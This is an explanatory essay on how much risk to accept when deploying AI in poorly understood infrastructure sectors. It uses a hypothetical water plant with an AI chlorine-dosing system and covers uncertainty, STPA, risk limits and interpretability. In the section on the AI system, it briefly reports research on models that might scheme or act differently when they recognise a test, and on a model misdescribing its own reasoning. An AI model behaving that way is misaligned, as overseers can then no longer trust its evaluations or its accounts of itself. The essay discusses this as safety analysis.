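# How Much Risk to Accept When Deploying AI in Sectors That Are Not Fully Understood

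## What a calculated risk is, and why AI makes it hard to calculate

A calculated risk is a chance of harm that somebody accepts on purpose, after working out how bad the harm could be, how likely it is and what there is to gain. Hospitals take such a risk whenever they give an anaesthetic. They know roughly what small share of patients will react badly, and they know that surgery without anaesthetic would be worse. Organisations in water, power, transport, medicine and finance now have to reason the same way about artificial intelligence (AI). This is harder because nobody can fully predict how the AI will behave, and often nobody can fully predict the plant, the grid or the market either.

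*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), says that infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations and are taking on new risks as a result, some of them "not yet well understood". It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. They have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper argues that the stakes are higher this time. A faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a faulty AI control system at a utility could leave people without power or water.

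### The basic terms

A hypothetical water plant, with invented figures, illustrates the terms. The plant serves 500,000 people, and an AI system sets how much chlorine it adds to the water to kill germs. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much is poisonous. A dangerous overdose that reached customers would kill five of them.

| Term | Meaning | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour that can lead to harm | The AI system orders far too much chlorine |
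| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | The chance that a dangerous overdose reaches customers, taken together with the five deaths |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards | The same chance and the same deaths, once the plant has fitted its protections |
| Acceptance criterion | The rule, fixed before the assessment, for how much residual risk is acceptable | The highest yearly chance of a fatal overdose that the utility will tolerate |
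| Developer | The organisation that builds the AI model or system (EU law calls it the provider) | The company that built the dosing system |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the AI system to use in its own operations | The water utility |
| Risk owner | The named person or body that accepts a residual risk and answers for it | A named executive, or the board, at the utility |

"Risk" has more than one meaning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a definition that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. That effect can be good or bad, so an unexpectedly low chemical bill would count. Safety engineers use a narrower meaning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards deal with the probability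 and severity of harm to people. The EU's AI Act also combines the probability of harm with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The narrower meaning is the useful one for a decision in which people might die.

According to a note in the ISO entry for residual risk, such risk "can contain unidentified risk", which matters a good deal for AI. Whoever signs for the dosing system therefore accepts the hazards on the list and any that the people who wrote it didn't think of.

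ISO calls risk acceptance an "informed decision to take a particular risk", which leaves open how informed the decision has to be. A risk should meet four conditions to be called "calculated". The stakes are known, in this case five lives. The odds are defensible, so the people who produced them can show where they came from and a sceptical engineer can check them. The risk offers a benefit to weigh against the harm, such as steadier disinfection or lower chemical use. The person who accepts the result is entitled to do so.

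It is easy to misjudge who is entitled to accept a risk. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a risk owner has both "accountability and authority". A night-shift operator who would be blamed for an overdose but has no power to switch the AI off has only the accountability. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to agree their appetite for AI risk in advance and ideally to have the departmental board sign it off. It also concedes that defining this appetite is widely considered the most challenging part of the exercise. The water plant has the further problem that customers bear the risk while somebody else accepts it for them.

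The AI system's benefit should also be measured against the plant's existing way of setting the dose, since human operators make mistakes too. ISO notes more generally that taking an opportunity and passing it up are both sources of risk.

With AI, the odds are usually the weakest of the four.

### Measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of why some odds are defensible and others aren't. He used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group.

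Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is reasoning alone, which is enough to work out the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die. The second is counting past cases. Nobody can work out the chance of a house fire by reasoning, but an insurer can count how many similar houses burned in past years. Knight's best example of counting is the champagne trade. Some bottles always burst, but a producer who knows that a near-constant share will burst can treat the loss as an ordinary cost and include it in the price. Any single bottle may burst, but this creates almost no uncertainty for the business as a whole.

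The remaining way is judgement. Knight imagined a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer studies the figures, forms an opinion, and may put a number on how confident he feels. But he has no set of sufficiently similar decisions to check that number against. Knight warned that such a number has the same form as a real probability. "One in ten thousand" looks the same whether it comes from forty years of pump records or from the judgement of three engineers.

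Knight did not think the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. Even insured houses are never exactly alike, and even a very strange decision resembles something, so real cases fall somewhere between the extremes. He also conceded, partly undercutting his own distinction, that someone facing a single isolated case will behave the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. That person has to act, and will use the best guess available.

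That's true up to a point, and a utility deciding about one plant may think it applies to its own case. But the utility has to justify its decision to other people. Outsiders can check a figure based on records but usually can't check one based on judgement, so it seems reasonable to ask for more caution when the figure is based on judgement.

A related distinction is between chance variation, which engineers call "aleatory" uncertainty, and lack of knowledge, which they call "epistemic" uncertainty. Knight used the example of an urn of red and black balls. A man who knows that there are three red balls for every black one still can't say which colour he will draw next, and studying the urn's contents further won't tell him. Another man, who knows only that both colours are present, would have to bet as if they were equally likely, but he could improve his odds by counting the balls.

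The plant faces both kinds of uncertainty. Years of records show how much the river water changes with the weather, but they can't predict next Tuesday's reading, so the plant needs spare capacity and room for error. Whether the AI system would overdose the water after a particular sensor fault may well have a definite answer that nobody has found yet, and testing can help find it.

Lack of knowledge can sometimes be measured. Someone who draws a hundred balls from the urn, putting each one back, can estimate the mixture and how far off that estimate is likely to be. If no draws are possible, or somebody keeps changing the balls, the result is unquantified uncertainty, which means ignorance to which nobody can assign a defensible probability.

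### From criterion to decision

Risk managers in most industries follow roughly the same sequence, which Ziosi and colleagues describe using the ISO standards. The organisation sets a criterion for acceptable risk, analyses the risk, and compares it with the criterion. It adds safeguards if the risk is too high, compares again, and then accepts or refuses the risk.

The criterion for acceptable risk comes before the estimate, because a team that already has an estimate and a launch date will be tempted to set the limit just above the estimate. The criterion may be a number, or a principle such as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), under which the organisation reduces risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

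Analysis means listing the hazards, tracing how each could lead to harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of that harm. The estimate without safeguards is the inherent risk. How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the harm. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5%. That may be adequate for ranking an office assistant's problems, but it is nearly useless for a fatal overdose, because a one in twenty-five chance and a one in a million chance both score 1, and the decision depends on which is closer to the truth.

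The organisation then compares the estimate with the criterion. If the risk is too high, it can drop the project, remove the hazard, make the harm less likely or less severe, or pass some of the liability to another party through insurance or a contract. Passing on liability deserves some suspicion because it can compensate victims' families but does nothing to reduce the harm. Ziosi and colleagues exclude it from their definition of mitigation for that reason.

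After adding safeguards, the organisation has to analyse the risk again, rather than subtract the safeguards' intended effect from the old estimate. ISO cautions, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, that controls do not always have the intended effect and that treating one risk can create another. For example, a device that caps the chlorine dose might protect customers from poisoning but stop the plant from disinfecting the water properly when the river is unusually dirty.

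If the residual risk now meets the criterion, the risk owner may accept it, normally based on a written justification such as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The organisation continues to monitor and review accepted risks. If the residual risk is still too high, the organisation either adds more safeguards and reassesses it, or refuses the risk, which means withdrawing the system if it is already in service.

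All of this assumes that the analysis produces an estimate reliable enough to compare with the organisation's criterion. If the likelihood is a guess, so is the comparison, however carefully the organisation chose the criterion.

### Two sources of ignorance

The water sector already uses AI, mostly to advise operators. According to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, facilities across the United States use machine learning to give operators a better picture of the plant, but operators still make the decisions. But Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial control equipment, describes a water agency where its AI directly controls how much air goes into a treatment basin. Because Rockwell is describing its own product, its account is better evidence that such control exists than that it works well.

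Part of the ignorance concerns the AI. Counting past failures is the obvious way to get defensible odds, but there is little data on them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so the incidents in them may be the ones that attracted publicity rather than the most probable or the most severe. Many AI safeguards are also recent, and some have no sustained record in real use. The organisation is therefore unsure how large the risk is before safeguards and how much they reduce it.

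AI systems also change. The UK government tells its departments in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* that there is "no 'final version' to validate against". Knight's champagne producer could rely on last year's breakages because the bottles were much the same from year to year. If a developer has just updated a utility's dosing model, the utility can't be sure that last year's record describes the current system.

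Ziosi and colleagues are writing about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their argument applies less to a small controller built only to set a chlorine dose, which can behave in far fewer ways and is much easier to test. But the short track record and the effect of updates apply to both.

The rest of the ignorance is about the sector's own systems and predates the AI. For example, *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), by the technology company Cognizant, lists what makes safe chlorine levels hard to maintain in a water distribution network: effects are delayed, demand keeps changing, and the response is nonlinear, so doubling the dose may not double the chlorine at the tap. Engineers have equations for how chlorine decays, but they know the equations are imperfect. A proposal on the Water Research Foundation's site describes a new dose controller for treated wastewater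 at the Nansemond plant of the US utility HRSD. It would combine a physical model of chlorine decay with a second model, learned from data, to predict the physical model's errors.

These two gaps in knowledge can easily overlap. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes software that learns which actions work best, starting with a plant's historical data, including its operators' choices. That data comes mainly from ordinary days. An emergency that the engineers have never seen won't be in it, so the AI is likely to be least reliable where the staff are least able to tell that it has gone wrong. Simulation can supply some of the missing data, but engineers build simulators from what they already understand about the plant. In Cognizant's chlorination work, the AI is a further step removed from the plant because the simulator takes a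 lot of computation to run and the developers use a neural network to approximate it.

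## What understanding the system would require

Complete understanding of the water plant would mean being able to predict what the plant and its AI system will do together in every state they can enter. A state consists of every sensor reading, valve position and pump speed at one moment, plus whatever the AI has stored from earlier. Nobody can have this kind of understanding, because there are too many states to check. Suppose the plant has 20 instruments, each with ten distinguishable readings. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a simulator checking a thousand per second would need more than three billion years to check them all. Even then it would have covered only single moments, and the right dose also depends on what happened in the past few hours.

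The count overstates the problem in one way. Engineers don't need to test a bridge with every possible weight, because physical things mostly change smoothly and a few tests let them infer what happens at the weights in between. Software can change abruptly. A program can work at 4.9 and 5.1 and fail at exactly 5 because a programmer left out an equals sign. A mathematical proof can cover every state of a small controller at once, but *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that a proof holds only within a formal model and its assumptions. If the model assumes a working chlorine probe, the proof doesn't apply once the probe breaks.

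Anyone who approves the dosing system will therefore understand only part of it. The gaps in their understanding may concern the plant, the AI, or how the two interact.

### The sector

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why some industrial systems are hard to understand. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, sorts systems by two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong.

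University staff can manage many unexpected interactions because they usually have days to sort them out, and engineers can manage a dam with little slack because they can follow what is happening. Perrow argued that systems with both unexpected interactions and little slack, such as nuclear plants, will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help much, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

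Perrow's claim is hard to test, because a complex plant with a clean record may not have had its accident yet. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to be both complex and tightly coupled, and found organisations that ran them with very few accidents. Perrow's two properties are still useful to a utility. A plant that stores a day's worth of treated water has time to catch an overdose before it reaches anyone. If the AI works so well that managers decide to store less, they make the plant more tightly coupled, even if every dose the AI sets is correct.

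The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that such a system can fail with little warning. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that the grid had passed the operators' standard security calculations that morning, which check that it can lose any single component and keep running. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, and none of those it lists involves AI.

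According to the timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), generators supplying 355 megawatts in Granada disconnected from the grid at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts was lost in Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The blackout was complete eight seconds later, according to Digital Substation.

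The trouble was high voltage. Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage passes a set level, and many of these had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage higher and triggered others. The grid automatically cut off customers to protect itself, which helps when there is too little power but couldn't stop the voltage from rising.

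Some of the causes were sensible actions. Earlier that day the operators had calmed swings in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. During those swings the voltage had been too low, so they had also switched off some of the equipment that lowers it. Staff had to switch this equipment by hand. Only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest.

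Investigators took almost eleven months to explain the Iberian blackout. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the expert panel's 262-page report of October 2025 described the sequence of events but not the root causes. A 49-member panel explained those in March 2026 and said that the remedies were already technically feasible, which suggests that engineers knew enough about the individual parts. But they hadn't foreseen how the parts would act together.

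Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such combinations in advance. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains why older methods miss them. Engineers have traditionally divided a system into parts, estimated how often each part fails, and combined the results. This works if the parts are independent and behave the same way alone as they do together. But an accident can also happen when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut off the engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded during descent, the movement produced false signals in the landing sensors, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements.

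STPA treats safety as a control problem. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes a basic loop in which a controller sends commands to a process, gets feedback, and keeps an internal model of the process's state. The lander's internal model wrongly indicated that it was on the ground.

The analysis has four steps. At the water plant, the analysts would begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths among customers, and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard in STPA is a condition of the whole system, so "water leaves the plant with too much chlorine" would qualify, but "the probe fails" is only one possible cause. Reversing the hazard gives the plant a rule to enforce: water that leaves it must stay within the chlorine limits.

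Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The AI controls the chlorine pump, and the probe sends readings back to it. Operators supervise the AI, and managers supervise the operators. The diagram can also include the developer, who sends updates, and the regulator.

The third step is to ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, shown here for the command "raise the dose".

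| How the command can be unsafe | At the water plant |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | Dirty river water arrives and the AI leaves the dose alone, so germs survive |
| The controller gives it | The AI raises the dose when the flow has just dropped, which causes an overdose |
| The timing or order is wrong | The AI raises the dose after the dirty water has already passed the pump |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The AI keeps the dose high after the river has cleared |

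Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might have no effect. Slime on the probe could make it read low, so the AI adds chlorine the water doesn't need. Or the AI could order a lower dose while a stuck valve keeps the dose high. The analysts turn each scenario into a requirement, such as a second probe of a different design.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. It is a worst-case method by design, so it lists an unsafe command even when a safeguard already exists. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons it found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, because Leveson developed the theory behind the method and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. The method also depends on what the analysts put in the diagram. Leveson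 and Thomas acknowledge that the diagram doesn't usually show which equipment is physically close together, so the analysts could miss a pipe that leaks onto a control cabinet.

Some organisations would struggle to draw the diagram. In Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, Martin Riley, chief technology officer of the security firm Bridewell, says the largest challenge in industrial control systems is knowing what equipment is there. Engineers can explain how a safety system works, he says, but not what network lies behind it or how many devices are connected to it. His firm sells security services to these organisations, so he has an interest in the problem sounding serious. But RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a similar gap in knowledge about AI, with limited visibility of where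 and how operators use it and no widely adopted way to assess its effect on the resilience of essential services.

### The AI system

An engineer can find out how an ordinary dosing controller works by reading its program. A neural network has no such program, because its developer makes it by adjusting a large set of unlabeled numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are good. The engineer can only test the network and try to work out what happens inside it.

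Testing shows what the AI did with the inputs the testers chose. Statistical methods can determine how many passes are needed to support a given failure rate. With the most capable models, it is also uncertain whether behaviour in a test matches behaviour in use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists objections to Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 model lacks the ability to scheme, which means covertly pursuing aims that its users don't share. The tests of stealth were deliberately less realistic than real use. The comparison with human performance reversed on two of five tasks. A model that recognised a test could also change its behaviour. A small controller with 20 inputs can't recognise a test, so its test results are a better guide to its behaviour in use, at least in conditions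 like those tested.

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out how it arrives at an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced parts of this process in one of its Claude models. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. So researchers can sometimes find the real mechanism, and the model's own account can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

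Researchers writing in 2026 don't treat the problem as solved. Barrett and colleagues still refer to the "inscrutability" of large neural networks. Dykstra writes that current systems sound about equally fluent whether or not what they say has a sound basis, and that a plausible explanation may have little to do with what produced the output. Interpretability can help explain a particular answer or find a particular fault, but it can't yet show that a large model is free of dangerous behaviour in untested conditions.

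### The two together

A utility that understood its plant and its AI separately could still fail to foresee how they would behave together. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, which blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived, even though the ferries and the devices had both worked as intended.

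At the water plant, the AI's decisions affect the data that people later use to judge it. If it always doses high on warm days, the plant's records will soon contain few recent warm days with a normal dose. Neither people nor an AI that learns from those records will be able to tell from them whether the high dose was necessary.

Both halves of the system also drift as the river changes, probes age, and the developer issues updates. Barrett and colleagues point to a less obvious kind of drift in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent can become more capable as it grows familiar with its surroundings and the people who review its work. Nobody has changed its configuration, so nothing prompts the organisation to test it again.

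A system can also change how people behave. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as a plane comes to a stop, and without that cue pilots braked harder and for longer. Operators at the water plant might check the dose less often after the AI has been right for six months, and might lose some of their skill at setting it by hand. Barrett and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their own example, where continued use of an AI may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. They rated this doubt high in severity and thought more evidence would not settle it.

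### How much understanding a decision needs

Barrett and colleagues propose a way to check whether a decision-maker understands enough. They worry that a good safety case is no longer reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, because teams are now under pressure to work faster and an AI can produce a coherent document even if no human understands it.

In Barrett and colleagues' method, the decision-maker has to understand four things. The safety justification is the argument and evidence that the system is safe. The system in context is the AI and everything around it that affects whether it can do harm. The decision in its frame covers what the decision is for and what happens if it is wrong. Frame selection is the reason for considering this decision rather than another. At the water plant, for example, better probes might steady the chlorine without any AI. The method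 treats frame selection as a gate, because someone can understand the other three and still be answering the wrong question.

Understanding always involves simplification, and the method requires people to identify and defend their simplifications. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls a good one a "felicitous falsehood", a description that is not literally true but is true enough to show how something works. For example, an engineer might assume that chlorine mixes instantly with all the water in a tank. That could be true enough for calculating the average dose over a day, but not for judging a short overdose, because the engineer would be treating a dangerous pulse of chlorine as if it were spread evenly through the tank.

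The written analysis also has to be consistent, tied to evidence, and checked against what people in other fields know. The decision-maker then shows five abilities for each of the four objects. Barrett and colleagues devised tests such as these:

| Ability | What the decision-maker must be able to do | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Rebuild the routes to harm with the safety case closed |
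| Explain | Put the argument into their own words | Explain the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions |
| Predict | Say what would happen if something changed | Predict the effects of six changes that an expert has kept secret, with at least five sound answers |
| Challenge | Find weaknesses in the argument | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis |
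| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

No executive can do all this for every part of a complicated system. The method allows decision-makers to rely on someone else's understanding, but they have to say where they do so and why that person deserves trust.

Decision-makers also need a register of what they don't understand. Each entry records how well they understand something and whether their decision depends on it. They can leave a gap if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, they have to close the gap, find someone whose understanding they have good reason to trust, or postpone the decision.

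Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the parts of experts and decision-makers. They set out to support the claim that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

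The team first hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that the model couldn't scheme, but it didn't transfer well. The argument relied on Google's own oversight of the AI and concerned much larger harms, which Barrett and colleagues take to mean losses above $1 billion. The team tested four of its simplifications, including the assumption that an AI's stealth is equivalent to a human's, and found none true enough. Three had too little evidence and became defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case. The team had already replaced the fourth.

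This led the team to change RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. The team also widened the system to include physical limits on the robots that would work regardless of their code. When the team compared its argument with government guidance on human insiders, it found further gaps. For instance, it had not considered that the AI might influence employees.

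The register shows that one team member understood only the role of Gemini's internal architecture and judged that the decision didn't depend on knowing more. Another had no understanding of where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from, even though the decision depended on knowing this. Nobody had derived the figure, as the team's own list of defeaters confirms.

The trial's main weakness is that the team wrote the tests but didn't try them on real decision-makers or even on themselves. The people who developed the method also judged how well it worked, using an invented company for which most of the evidence had yet to be gathered. The method clearly helped them find gaps in an argument, but nobody yet knows whether an executive who passes the tests makes better decisions than one who fails. It's also unclear how far a chief executive can trust a technical director who relies on a head of research,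 who in turn relies on the safety engineers.

Even so, the register's second question is a good way to judge how much understanding is enough. It also shows that a utility can reduce how much it needs to understand. Suppose the water plant fits a pump that physically can't deliver a dangerous dose. To assess the risk of poisoning, the utility then needs to know much less about how the AI responds to a faulty probe and more about the pump, which is far easier to inspect. It would still have to consider the risk of too little chlorine.

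Dykstra is more concerned with what the whole organisation knows and can act on. He argues that partial understanding is unavoidable and that the aim should be to make it accountable, which requires six conditions. The examples here are from the water plant:

- The scope is limited and the assumptions are explicit. The utility writes down that its tests covered normal river conditions with working probes.
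- People can inspect the evidence. An engineer can look at the test records without relying on a summary by the AI.
- Somebody is responsible. A named person or role accepts the evidence and the doubt that remains.
- The remaining unknowns are visible. The utility records that nobody has tested the AI during a flood.
- The right people can act on what they know. The night operator has the information, time and authority to switch to manual dosing.
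- The understanding is kept up to date. A new pump or a software update prompts a check on whether the old evidence still applies.

An organisation can test the last condition by deliberately making a change, such as altering a sensor's settings in a simulation, and timing how long it takes anyone to notice that the old evidence no longer holds. Dykstra calls this delay "invalidation latency". He acknowledges that his proposal is a framework rather than a finished method, and that a list of unknowns can only contain those somebody has thought of.

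### Whether good results can replace understanding

Some people think that requiring this understanding asks too much, because good results matter more than explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argues this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London argues that they were right to use these drugs, because careful studies can show that a treatment works even if its mechanism is unknown. Theories about mechanisms are often wrong, and treatments that made sense in theory have failed in trials. He thinks it would be a mistake to reject a more accurate AI system in favour of a less accurate one that doctors can explain.

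In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against using black boxes, models whose workings people can't follow, for high-stakes decisions. Developers often add a second, simpler model to explain a black box. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. She also disputes that people have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based mainly on age and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

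London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. London defends black boxes that have proved more accurate, while Rudin doubts that black boxes are usually more accurate when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful measurements. The harder case for both is a system that nobody can put through a proper trial.

London's argument depends on trials, which work for aspirin because there are many patients, their results are largely independent, and the drug stays the same. The utility could run a similar trial of everyday performance by having the AI and the operators set the dose in alternate weeks. This would show whether the AI keeps chlorine steadier, but almost nothing about a fatal overdose that might happen once in many thousands of years. The developer may also update the AI before the trial ends. A national grid is even harder to test, because there is only one and nobody can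 black it out as an experiment. London's reasoning doesn't support accepting a black box in these cases, because the evidence that would replace understanding doesn't exist.

Rudin's argument is stronger for the water plant. Flow, temperature, cloudiness and chlorine level are the kind of measurements she has in mind. If the dosing model is a short formula, an engineer can check what it would do with readings that have never occurred at the plant. The utility could reasonably insist on such a model unless the developer can show that a black box is much better. Her argument is weaker for tasks such as interpreting free text or camera images, where readable models have mostly been less accurate.

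A readable model also solves only part of the problem. The engineer can see what dose the formula would set in an unprecedented flood, but may not know the right dose.

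## Where to set the limit of acceptable risk

However well a utility understands its dosing system, some chance of a fatal overdose will remain, and somebody has to decide how large a chance is acceptable. That decision depends on how much protection people are owed and what they would give up for more, so engineering alone can't settle it.

Regulators in older industries have been setting limits on acceptable risk for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sorts their criteria by the idea behind them. Some regulators believe everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so they fix a maximum risk for any one person, whatever the benefits. Others compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent. Others demand the best protection that technology can offer.

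HSE found fault with each approach when regulators use it alone. A fixed maximum encourages assessors to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits puts no upper limit on the risk. Demanding the best technology would require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines factory. HSE therefore combines the approaches in a framework with three zones. It rules out risks in the unacceptable zone unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. It usually requires no further action to reduce risks in the broadly acceptable zone. The tolerable zone lies between these two and covers risks that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, such as a water supply, while expecting somebody to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

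### Limits on the risk to one person

HSE sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ...", and at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers. For both groups, it considers a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable.

The upper limits come from HSE's earlier work on nuclear power stations. A later edition of that work, on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that exactly the same limits don't apply to every industry. HSE also calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, but the risk consultants Burnup and Smith report that industry widely uses them to set the boundaries between the zones.

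HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate among British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. The public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, below even the broadly acceptable level. HSE still enforced gas safety firmly, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and the danger fell on their tenants.

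The water plant shows how loose an individual limit can be. A fatal overdose kills five of the plant's 500,000 customers, so each customer's risk of death per overdose is 1 in 100,000. The number of overdoses that the limit would tolerate is:

overdoses per year = individual limit × people exposed ÷ deaths per overdose

HSE's limit for the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year. For a plant that serves 500,000 people, where a fatal overdose kills five, that allows ten fatal overdoses a year (1/10,000 × 500,000 ÷ 5). No utility would still be operating after the second. The calculation is correct, but the limit only caps each person's risk, and in a large population each person bears a small share of the total. If the plant served five million people and an overdose still killed five, the same limit would allow a hundred fatal overdoses a year.

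The average is also misleading if some customers are more exposed than others. Suppose all five deaths would occur among the 5,000 people living closest to the plant, where the chlorine is least diluted. Their risk is then 1 in 1,000 per overdose, and the limit allows only one overdose in ten years. An assessor should therefore calculate the risk for the most exposed customers as well as the average risk.

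German railway engineers developed a stricter limit of the same kind, called minimum endogenous mortality, which the European railway standard EN 50126 describes. "Endogenous" deaths are those from causes within the body, such as disease. In rich countries they are rarest among children aged about 5 to 15, at around 2 in 10,000 a year. The principle is that a new technical system shouldn't noticeably add to this rate. Engineers interpret "noticeably" as 5%, which gives a limit of 1 death per 100,000 people per year. This approach is attractive because it starts from a measured death rate. But the 5% is a convention, children's death rates have fallen since engineers chose the baseline, and the limit would still allow one fatal overdose a year at the water plant.

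### Limits on a single kind of failure

Aviation regulators limit how often a particular failure may happen, rather than the risk to a passenger. For large passenger aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition, which usually means one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board, must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft systems, explains how regulators set the limit for catastrophic failures. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so all systems together could cause at most one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic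 failure conditions, and gave each one a hundredth of the allowance, or one per billion flight hours.

The best-known number in safety engineering, aviation's "one in a billion per hour", was calculated by dividing a decades-old accident rate by a rough, round number. It has still worked well, partly because regulators don't rely on it alone. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer says that failure is. For software, they require a more rigorous development process when an error would have worse consequences, and they don't ask for a failure probability. A utility that wrote "one in a billion per hour" into a contract for an AI system would be applying the number to software, which aviation regulators don't do.

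The aviation method does usefully show why a limit has to be divided up. The limit for a whole aircraft or water plant has to cover every way it could kill people, so the AI system can have only part of that limit.

### Limits on accidents that kill several people at once

People react differently to fifty deaths in one explosion than to fifty separate deaths spread over a year, so some regulators set a further limit on large accidents. They draw it as a line on a graph called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The line slopes downwards because larger accidents must be rarer to be acceptable.

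HSE gives one point on such a line, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk to the people living around them, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. The figure therefore reflects what one government was willing to accept at a particular site.

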